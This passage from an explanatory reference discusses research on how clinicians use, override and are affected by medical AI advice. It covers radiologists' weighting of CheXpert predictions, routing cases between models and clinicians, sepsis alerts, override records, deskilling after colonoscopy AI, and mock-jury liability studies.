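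Lopez and colleagues found two fairly simple ways to reduce the steering. In the three models they tried, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. Running the same question 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged across the models.

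Keeping the first opinions apart would be simpler still. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask vendors for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI system each record an impression before seeing the other's. The physician could share their reasoning with the model afterwards, since an expert's notes may improve its answer. Agreement between the two original impressions would be some evidence that they are correct, but weaker evidence than it appears, because both would usually rest on the same notes and test results.

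## Experiments on dividing cases between clinicians and models

Experiments that plant errors in a model's advice show how clinicians respond when the advice is wrong. A hospital also needs to know how well clinicians perform with the advice across ordinary cases, in which the model is usually right. If they use the advice well, they should see it in every case. Otherwise, it may be better to let the model decide some cases and have clinicians decide the rest without it.

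### Radiologists with and without advice

The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists got the X-ray alone, with an AI model's probability for each finding, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

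Most of the radiologists read each case once. Another 33, all from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read 50 cases without the AI predictions and then again with them. These repeat readings showed how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed.

Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors mostly follow up the patients they already suspect, so outcomes are missing for everyone else (the selective labels problem). The study therefore used the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai as its reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they assigned was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the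 chest.

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice did not make them more accurate on average. Without advice or clinical history, the average gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the right answer (0 or 1) was 0.226. Clinical history reduced that gap by 4%, while the AI advice increased it by about 1%, which could easily be chance. The radiologists did use the advice, which brought their probabilities 18% closer to the model's, and they took about 4% longer when they had it.

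The average combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists did better with the advice when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when the model was unsure. Radiologists who were unsure themselves also tended to do better with the advice, while those who were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there tended to do worse.

The finding that the model beat 78% of the radiologists depends heavily on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers used the pooled opinions of the participating radiologists, the model beat only 43% to 48% of them. The finding that advice didn't help is more robust. Under the alternative standards the researchers tried, the effect of advice ranged from a 3% fall in the average gap to a 9% rise.

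CheXpert dates from 2019, and the first version of the paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) came out three years before the current one. A newer model might well beat more than 78% of radiologists, but its advice wouldn't necessarily help them more, because CheXpert's advice failed to help due to how radiologists combined it with their own reading.

### How much weight the advice received

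To find out how the radiologists had misused the advice, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation with two weights, b and d, to the repeat readings:

odds after advice = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d.

In logarithmic form, b multiplies the term for the model's prediction and d multiplies the term for the radiologist's own reading. If both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, this is the ordinary rule for updating odds. A radiologist shows automation bias when b is greater than d, which gives the model too much weight relative to their own reading, and automation neglect when b is smaller than d, which gives it too little.

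A radiologist who shows correlation neglect uses the wrong likelihood ratio. The correct ratio counts only what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading, but a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the two uses the ratio for patients in general. The researchers could not observe what each radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they used the probabilities the radiologist had given without the AI in its place. They then trained a program to estimate the chance of disease from those probabilities and the model's, which gave them the correct ratio. They checked whether this ratio or the general one better explained what radiologists reported after seeing the prediction.

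The general ratio fitted much better, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists seem to have made both mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were all new, and they did not adjust for the large part that was not new.

The two mistakes partly offset each other. In the earlier example, a clinician whose estimate was 10% saw a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8. The correct new estimate was 47% if the model's evidence was entirely new and 10% if none of it was. A radiologist with the estimated weights would move to about 20%, which is much too low in the first case and too high in the second.

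Sometimes the radiologist adjusts their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, and the model gives one patient a probability of 30%. For a random patient, this is evidence for the finding. But suppose the radiologist can see a cloudy patch and already puts the probability at 60%. The model usually gives high scores to patients who have both the patch and the finding, so a score of only 30% may be evidence against the finding. A radiologist with the estimated weights would still raise the estimate, to about 64%.

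The researchers sorted the readings by how the model's evidence changes once one allows for what the radiologist already knew:

| The AI's evidence, after allowing for the radiologist's reading | Share of readings | Change in average gap with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Points the same way and is at least as strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Points the same way but is weaker | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Points the other way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

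The advice helped a lot in a quarter of the readings and did a smaller amount of harm in the other three quarters. Because the harm was spread over more readings, it almost exactly offset the benefit, and the average effect was close to zero.

This pattern is also the best evidence for correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues prove that advice never worsens the decisions of a radiologist whose only mistake is to underweight it. Such a radiologist adjusts in the right direction, but too little. Automation neglect alone therefore can't explain the harm.

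The evidence for automation neglect is weaker. It depends on treating the radiologists' stated probabilities as accurate, but a radiologist who says 30% may be right only 15% of the time. When the researchers corrected the unaided probabilities for this, the estimates became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. Radiologists still gave the AI's evidence less than its full weight, but they underweighted their own evidence by nearly the same amount. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best.

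The advice also affected radiologists differently, and 48% of them did better on average with it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

All of this concerns findings that radiologists can see. If the model used a signal that no clinician can see, the low weight clinicians give the model would be the main problem, because they would make little use of evidence that is almost entirely new to them.

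### Underusing good advice and following bad advice

This is compatible with the planted-error experiments, in which clinicians followed wrong advice too readily. Those experiments measure the response to wrong advice, whereas b measures the weight given to all advice, most of which is useful. A clinician who gives every prediction a quarter of its proper weight will still move toward the wrong answer when a prediction is wrong.

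One experiment found both problems in the same clinicians. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine American states nine cases each of acute respiratory failure, the condition in their earlier study of biased models. The first three cases came without AI. The clinicians judged the same three possible causes as in the earlier study and chose treatments. The model had made 135 predictions about 45 patients, and the researchers divided the predictions into a large group that was mostly right and a small group that was mostly wrong.

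| | Model's accuracy | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians shown the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 predictions, mostly right | 91% | 80% | 85% |
| 28 predictions, mostly wrong | 10% | 66% | 56% |

In both rows the clinicians moved less than halfway towards the model. They gained 5 of a possible 11 points from the good predictions and lost 10 of a possible 56 to the bad ones. A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that clinicians rely on AI too little, and one who saw only the second would conclude that they rely on it too much.

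Clinicians probably give advice more weight in some settings than in others. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions swayed the inexperienced radiologists far more than a weight of a quarter would suggest. This may be because the advice was a definite category instead of a probability and came after a run of correct suggestions.

Training clinicians to trust a model more would raise the 85% in the table but lower the 56%, and training them to trust it less would do the reverse. Weighted by the number of predictions in each row, the clinicians' accuracy was about 77% without the model and 79% with it. To improve by a large amount, clinicians would need to know which predictions to follow, and they often can't tell. The alternative is to decide before anyone reads the case whether the clinician, the model or both should handle it.

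### Letting the model decide the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate how a hospital should divide X-rays. For each level of the model's score, they compared the model alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding.

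The best division depends on how much a missed finding costs. For cloudy areas in the lung, the model should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction is rarely the best option. When the model is confident that the finding is absent, seeing its prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the model's own answer is even better. When the model is unsure, the radiologist does better without the prediction.

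If a radiologist could combine the evidence perfectly and a miss cost more than $100, many more cases should go to that radiologist together with the model's prediction. Even at $10,000 per miss, the model should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only agree with it. The advice to keep clinicians and models apart therefore depends on the mistakes people currently make, and better training or software could overturn it.

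A hospital could not adopt this division as it stands. The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist examines the whole X-ray. If a radiologist still has to look for broken ribs, letting the model decide about the lungs saves little time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment, even after learning that the easy ones had gone to the model.

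Two members of the team addressed the second problem in a later study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which tested their policy on fact-checking, not medicine. They recruited members of the public online to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true, and gave them a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

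Their method needs only one curve, V(x), which they call a sufficient statistic. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that the AI gives a probability of x that the statement is true. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The policy lets the AI decide when that probability is higher than V(x), and otherwise gives the statement to a person. The method doesn't require knowing why people make mistakes, because the curve already includes the effects of their biases and any loss of effort.

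At x = 0.5, the AI was right half the time and people were right 62% of the time. At x = 0.81, the AI was right 81% of the time and people 79%, although they could have matched the AI by copying it. People and the AI were equally accurate at x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so people judged the statements between those values and the AI decided the rest. The team then tested this and other policies on a new group of participants.

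| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat every other arrangement, but it beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points. Once the AI had handled the statements with confident predictions, showing people its probability on the others made almost no difference. This agrees with the radiology result, even though the participants and the task were quite different. When people had to decide every statement, a signal with three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) worked as well as the exact probability.

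The participants also underused the AI's advice, apparently because they were overconfident rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. If clinicians are also overconfident, showing them how often their own confident judgments are wrong may help more than telling them how accurate a model is.

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. People would still decide a substantial share of the statements under this policy, though far fewer than before, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

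The thresholds, and even the method, may not transfer directly to a hospital. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which tends to fail when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. That overlap was small in fact-checking but is large when a radiologist and a model read the same X-ray. The policy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although the method can accommodate other goals. Most importantly, the policy relies on the model's probabilities being well calibrated at the extremes. If a model gave a collapsed lung a 2% probability because the patient had no chest drain, it would be confidently wrong, and under this policy no radiologist would look at the X-ray. Breast screening trials have tested a related approach, in which a model's risk score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram.

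### Hiding unreliable predictions

Selective prediction is a more cautious approach in which the clinician still decides every case, but the system withholds predictions it rates as unreliable and tells the clinician that it has done so. Researchers who simulate such systems usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as they would without the model. The division of X-rays between radiologists and CheXpert rests on the same assumption.

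Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption. About half of their clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The others saw a message in place of the 28 predictions that were mostly wrong, and made those diagnoses themselves. Accuracy on these diagnoses was 66% without AI, 56% when clinicians saw the predictions and 64% when the message replaced them.

However, the clinicians made different mistakes. Wrong predictions had raised the false alarm rate from 27% to 43%, and hiding them lowered it to 21%. But the clinicians now missed 46% of the diagnoses that were present, compared with 39% without AI, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. The relative increase in missed treatments was 35%, which was statistically significant. Overall treatment accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, only about halfway back to the 64% achieved without AI.

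The clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring everyone in the group to correctly answer a question about what a hidden prediction meant before continuing. Alternatively, the diagnoses with visible predictions may have been more prominent in the clinicians' minds. A clinician who sees that the system predicts heart failure, but sees no prediction for pneumonia, can easily settle on heart failure. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the system had withheld a prediction. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but any of them should concern a hospital that is more worried about missed pneumonia than about unnecessary antibiotics.

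The experiment also favored selective prediction, because the researchers knew the right answers when they chose by hand which predictions to hide. This was a sensible way to isolate the clinicians' reaction, but a real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Hiding only the 28 bad predictions would raise accuracy across the 135 predictions by about 1.7 points, compared with showing them all. If a real system also hid 28 predictions but only half were bad, and clinicians fell back to their unaided accuracy on the good ones it hid, the gain would be about 0.3 points, perhaps too little to justify the extra missed treatments.

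### Learning to defer

A fixed rule such as "hide everything between 33% and 69%" uses only the model's own score. A more ambitious system would also learn what clinicians are good at, an approach computer scientists call learning to defer. Its two main parts are a predictor, which is the diagnostic model, and a router (often called a rejector), which assigns each case to the model or a clinician.

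Training needs a loss function, a number that measures how bad each of the router's choices was. In its simplest form, the loss for one case is

loss = (1 if the chosen reader is wrong, 0 if right) + the cost of using that reader.

Suppose using the model adds nothing to the loss and asking a radiologist adds 0.05. If the model has a 12% chance of being wrong about an X-ray and the radiologist a 4% chance, the expected losses are 0.12 for the model and 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 for the radiologist, so the router should choose the radiologist. If the model's chance of error is only 7%, the router should choose the model, even though the radiologist is more accurate. The router has to estimate these chances from past cases.

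It is hard to train a router directly on its number of errors, because the usual training methods make many small adjustments and an error count changes in jumps. Researchers therefore use a smooth approximation, called a surrogate loss, and prove that a router trained on it will approach the best choices under suitable conditions. They can train the router without changing the predictor, which suits hospitals because they often buy models they cannot alter.

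*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested routers that divided the 324 X-rays from the radiology experiment between radiologists and a model. Earlier studies had mostly used simulated clinicians. The routers could also send an X-ray to a radiologist together with the model's prediction. The best router was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38.2% of the cases to radiologists. The best simple alternative, having radiologists read every X-ray with the model's prediction, was right 92.3% of the time. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, and radiologists alone 91.9%.

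A gain of five points would be impressive, but this one is hard to interpret. A different mix of radiologists read each X-ray, and no single radiologist provided enough readings to train on, so Sun and colleagues pooled them into one imaginary reader. Pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, and no hospital could send an X-ray to this pooled reader. Pooling may also help explain why assistance looked so useful here when Agarwal and colleagues, with the same patients, rarely found an assisted radiologist to be the best choice. The two studies also covered different sets of findings.

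A router that received only the name of the disease, with no X-ray and no prediction, also scored 97.5%. It had no information about individual patients, so it could not have been picking out the difficult ones. It had learned which reader to use for each disease, and a hospital could write that down as a short table. When the same type of router also received the image, its accuracy fell to 94.4%, probably because 324 X-rays are too few to learn from.

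Accuracy is also a misleading measure when most findings are rare. In the original data, the panel judged the findings with AI predictions to be present only about 4% of the time, or about 5% including the general label "abnormal". A program that always answered "absent" would therefore agree with the panel about 95% of the time, more often than the model or the radiologists did. Sun and colleagues did not compare their router with such a program. If they also used the panel's judgments as the standard, the router could have gained much of its advantage by sending each rare finding to whichever reader seldom reports it. Sensitivity for each disease would show whether that happened.

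The researchers repeated the experiment on two larger collections of X-rays, where their method scored 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 91.0% and 94.0% for the best alternatives. Those collections have real readings from unaided radiologists but none from radiologists with AI advice. The researchers simulated the answers of both the model and the assisted radiologists by starting from the right answer and flipping it at a rate set for each disease, so the results cannot show how real radiologists would respond to guidance.

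The standard version of learning to defer, in which the router chooses only between the model and an unaided radiologist, scored 92.0% on the original X-rays, no better than the model alone. The formal surrogate loss also did worse than a simpler method that predicts whether each reader will be right. With so few cases, these results are weak evidence against the theory, whose guarantees assume plenty of data. But nobody has yet shown, with real readings, that a router can identify which individual patients need a radiologist.

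### What a router has to learn from

A router learns from a reference standard whether the clinician or the model is right, so it also learns the standard's mistakes. If a panel of radiologists marks a model's correct detections as false alarms because no radiologist can see the pattern, the router will learn to send those patients to a radiologist, who will miss the disease. Developers can avoid this only where they have a better standard, such as a definitive test or later outcomes.

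The router also needs data on how each option would have done on the same kind of case. Collecting these data takes a lot of clinicians' time, as the radiology experiment showed, because they have to read cases both with and without the advice. The readings go out of date when the hospital updates the model or hires new staff, or when its clinicians grow used to the system.

A router's training cases must resemble the cases it will later assign. In the chest X-ray audit, most of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. A router trained on those X-rays could learn to let the network decide collapsed-lung cases alone. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, it would then send the network the cases on which the network is least reliable.

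Once a router is running, this kind of mistake is harder to discover because no radiologist reads the X-rays that the model decides. A hospital could send a small random sample of them to a radiologist, without revealing the model's answer, and follow up the patients on whom the radiologist and the model disagree.

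## Overrides in hospital records, and how juries and regulators judge them

Hospital software usually logs what clinicians do with its advice, so hospitals have years of data on real cases where clinicians disagreed with it. The longest-running data come from prescribing software, which warns doctors when an order conflicts with something such as the patient's allergies, other drugs or kidney function. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI, and doctors can usually check them against the patient's record. These data therefore show how clinicians respond to constant automated advice that they can verify.

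### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors override most drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Reviewers in each study also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table shows the lowest and highest figures reported.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
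|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with each other, but different studies used different criteria, which probably explains some of the spread.

A high override rate can mean bad alerts or careless doctors. In one of the reviewed studies, doctors overrode 93.0% of dose alerts, and the reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about patients' kidney function, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors made about 55 inappropriate overrides for every 100 kidney alerts, compared with about 10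 for every 100 dose alerts.

Most appropriate overrides of kidney alerts involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function. The latest result triggered the alert, but the doctor could see from earlier ones that the drug was probably safe. Earlier results like these give the doctor an independent reason that justifies an override, and a reviewer can find them in the record afterwards.

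Even counting overrides is hard. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* notes that many physicians changed an order when an alert appeared and later re-entered the original prescription. The study therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that looked only at the first response to the alert would have recorded these physicians as following the advice.

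### Sepsis warnings from Epic

Sepsis warnings are harder to verify, because they are supposed to arrive before the signs are clear. The most widely used sepsis warnings in the United States come from Epic Systems, a company that sells medical records software. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model on close to 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They excluded scores that arrived after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

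Epic's figures were higher partly because its developers dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, cites a later evaluation in which the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

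This is an extreme case of overlap between a model's evidence and a clinician's. An alert that depends on the doctor's own suspicion will often be correct, but it gives the doctor no new information. According to the same commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If the alerts there were about as accurate as in Michigan, roughly one in eight was a real case, so ignoring any one of them was usually harmless.

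In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and compared it with the first version on the same patients.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
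| AUC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model also depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model was typically ahead of clinicians, by 1.4 hours at one system and up to 7.1 hours at another.

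Most alerts would still be false, however. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it can raise many alerts for one patient. If a high score counted as correct only when sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case. Scores also weren't comparable between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse who moved from one to the other couldn't interpret a score of 25 the same way.

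By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first. Override rates from the two groups would be hard to compare, because clinicians are more often right to override the weaker model.

### What clinicians did with TREWS alerts

Johns Hopkins developed another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and kept unusually good records of how clinicians responded to it. Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals and raised alerts on 31,591 of them. It flagged 82% of the patients whom researchers later identified as having had sepsis. A clinician who opened an alert could record whether they thought the patient had sepsis at that moment.

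Clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts, compared with 13% for the Epic model, and confirmed 38% of those they responded to. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often each response matched the later diagnosis.

| Clinician's response | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 | 51% |
| Dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | about 12% |

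About 25% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so the clinicians' judgment added a lot to the model's predictions. But about one in eight patients whose alerts were dismissed still had sepsis. That rate is high enough to justify another look, since rechecking a patient takes little time and untreated sepsis can kill. Some of these patients developed sepsis only after the dismissal, so the clinician was right at the time.

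Clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, was younger or was severely ill in other ways. A missing symptom is a reasonable ground for doubt, but the model is also most likely to provide information the clinician lacks when symptoms aren't obvious. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' symptoms. Workload may explain this, but it is not a good reason to override an alert. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used the system dismissed fewer true alerts.

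Patients with sepsis received an antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if clinicians dismissed it or didn't respond. In a later multisite study by the Hopkins team, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among septic patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts nobody confirmed in that time.

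The study did not randomise anyone, so it does not establish that dismissing the other alerts caused deaths. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways, and such patients are more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert. The researchers adjusted for recorded measures of severity, but they could not adjust for the unrecorded things that doctors also react to at the bedside.

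### Why an override rate can't show whether overriding helped

The deeper difficulty is that outcomes are often known only for patients whom someone chose to test or treat, which is the selective labels problem. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients for a disease that only a biopsy can confirm. Doctors override 600 of the flags and order biopsies for the other 400 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The hospital's records would look the same in both of these situations:

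| | Doctors recognise most false alarms | Doctors choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 600 | 600 |
| Patients biopsied | 400 | 400 |
| Disease found by biopsy | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Disease among overridden patients, unknown to the hospital | 30 (5%) | 300 (50%) |

If a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 10%, the overrides in the first column were right on average. The overrides in the second column left 300 sick people undiagnosed. Every number the hospital has is the same in both columns, including the 60% override rate.

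Some of the undiagnosed patients will eventually return with symptoms, so the hospital's records can reveal missed cases of a disease that develops quickly. A slow cancer might take years to cause symptoms, and by then the patient might be at another hospital.

Clinicians' decisions can affect the reference standard for sepsis too. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if someone had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A doctor who wrongly overrode an alert and ordered neither would have kept the patient out of the sepsis count, making the override look correct. This probably affects few severe cases, because patients who get much worse will usually receive both, but it matters more for milder infections that clear up without treatment.

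Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by judging the reasons for an override instead of its outcome, as they do for drug alerts. This works if the record includes the reasons and a person can assess them. If an ECG model detects something no cardiologist can see, a reviewer would have no better basis for judging the override than the cardiologist had for making it.

### Designs that recover some of the missing outcomes

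One solution is to compare clinicians with different override habits. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients in the example all saw Doctor A, another 1,000 saw Doctor B, and the patients were assigned at random. Doctor B overrides only 400 flags and orders biopsies for the other 600 patients, finding 240 cases.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 600 | 400 | 200 |
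| Biopsies | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Cases found | 200 | 240 | 40 |

Because the two groups of patients are similar, the 40 cases found by the extra 200 biopsies show what Doctor A was missing. That rate of 20% is above the 10% threshold, so Doctor A should have overridden fewer flags. The result also rules out the first column of the previous table, in which only 30 of Doctor A's overridden patients had the disease. It gives no information about the 400 flags in each group that even Doctor B overrode.

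The comparison works only if patients are assigned to doctors more or less by chance. That is plausible in an emergency department, where patients see whoever is on shift, but less so in a clinic where they choose their doctor. In the study of kidney alerts, the most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of alerts and a comparison group dismissed 78.9%. The method needs this kind of variation, but the frequent overriders may have had different kinds of patients.

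The method also assumes that Doctor B would have ordered a biopsy for everyone Doctor A did, plus some others. This fails if the doctors differ in skill as well as caution. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often from chest X-rays also missed more cases, which would not happen if they differed from their colleagues only in caution.

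A more direct method is to test a random sample of the patients whose predictions were overridden. In the biopsy example, testing 60 of the 600 would find about three cases if the doctors were good at recognising false alarms and about 30 if they were choosing at random. Few people would agree to a biopsy for research, but an ultrasound after an overridden ECG prediction is harmless. A hospital could find out fairly cheaply whether its cardiologists should be overriding an ECG model at all.

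Researchers can also hide the advice from some clinicians. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, did this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes during each visit and issued a red warning if it found a potentially serious problem, but some clinicians never saw the warnings. About 40% of those clinicians' visits ended with a red warning still active, compared with about 20% when clinicians could see the warnings.

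The comparison with hidden warnings shows that clinicians were acting on about half of the serious warnings. Without it, a reader might have thought that they were ignoring the system in a fifth of visits. The comparison doesn't show that they were right to act, because the model's output determined both when a warning was issued and when the problem counted as gone. Checking that requires independent reviewers or data on patients' outcomes.

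### Losing the ability to override

Records from a system's first year may also be a poor guide to later years if clinicians lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened at four Polish centres. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the live video, but they still performed some colonoscopies without it.

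Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months after. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to trainees failing to learn. One explanation is that the doctors had become used to waiting for the system to mark growths and searched less carefully when it was off.

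However, the study compared different patients in different periods, so something other than skill may have changed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, which is lower than the unaided rate before AI arrived. Either the doctors' skills declined so much that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. In the second case, lost skill would not explain all of the six-point drop. A few months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability they had built over years.

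The study measured what doctors found on their own, not how they responded to wrong advice. But overriding a system that has missed a growth requires the same skill, because the doctor has to notice the growth without help. If that skill declines, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the system's errors will have a weaker safeguard each year, and nobody will notice as long as the system works. The hospital could check for this decline by regularly turning the system off for a random set of procedures, as the Polish centres could have done before and after any change.

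Advice can also teach clinicians. At Penda, those who saw the warnings gradually triggered fewer of them, which suggests that they were learning what the model would flag. The effect may have differed from colonoscopy because the Penda system checked work that clinicians had already done, while the colonoscopy system did part of the searching for them. Clinicians have no skill to lose when people have never been able to see the signal, but there is a danger that cardiologists will stop asking whether a patient's other symptoms fit the prediction.

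### How mock juries judge an override

A clinician deciding whether to override an AI also has to consider what will happen if the override is wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge such mistakes in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied only what the participants read about AI.

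| What participants read about the brain scan | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about a third |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in every version. In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when AI had found the abnormality.

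There is some reason to blame the radiologist more for overriding a correct flag, because the flag was a warning to look again. How much more depends on how often such flags are right. In the screening example from the start of this reference, a radiologist who overrode 12 flags would be right about 11 times, and only the patient whose flag was correct would have a reason to sue. Juries therefore see only the overrides that turned out badly. Hospitals have the opposite problem, because they often can't see the bad ones.

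Telling participants about the system's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Bernstein says this is because people tend to think of AI as "magic" until they learn that it also makes mistakes. A jury most needs to know how often the system is right when it flags something a radiologist has judged normal. Few hospitals are likely to know this unless they have followed up some of their overrides.

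How a radiologist works with the AI system also matters. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment with a similar brain scan, in which the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the missed bleeding worse. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, but participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had examined the scan both before and after seeing the AI result (a double read) than after a single read. Judging before seeing the AI result did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment resist a failing system, but it seems to make an override look more careful.

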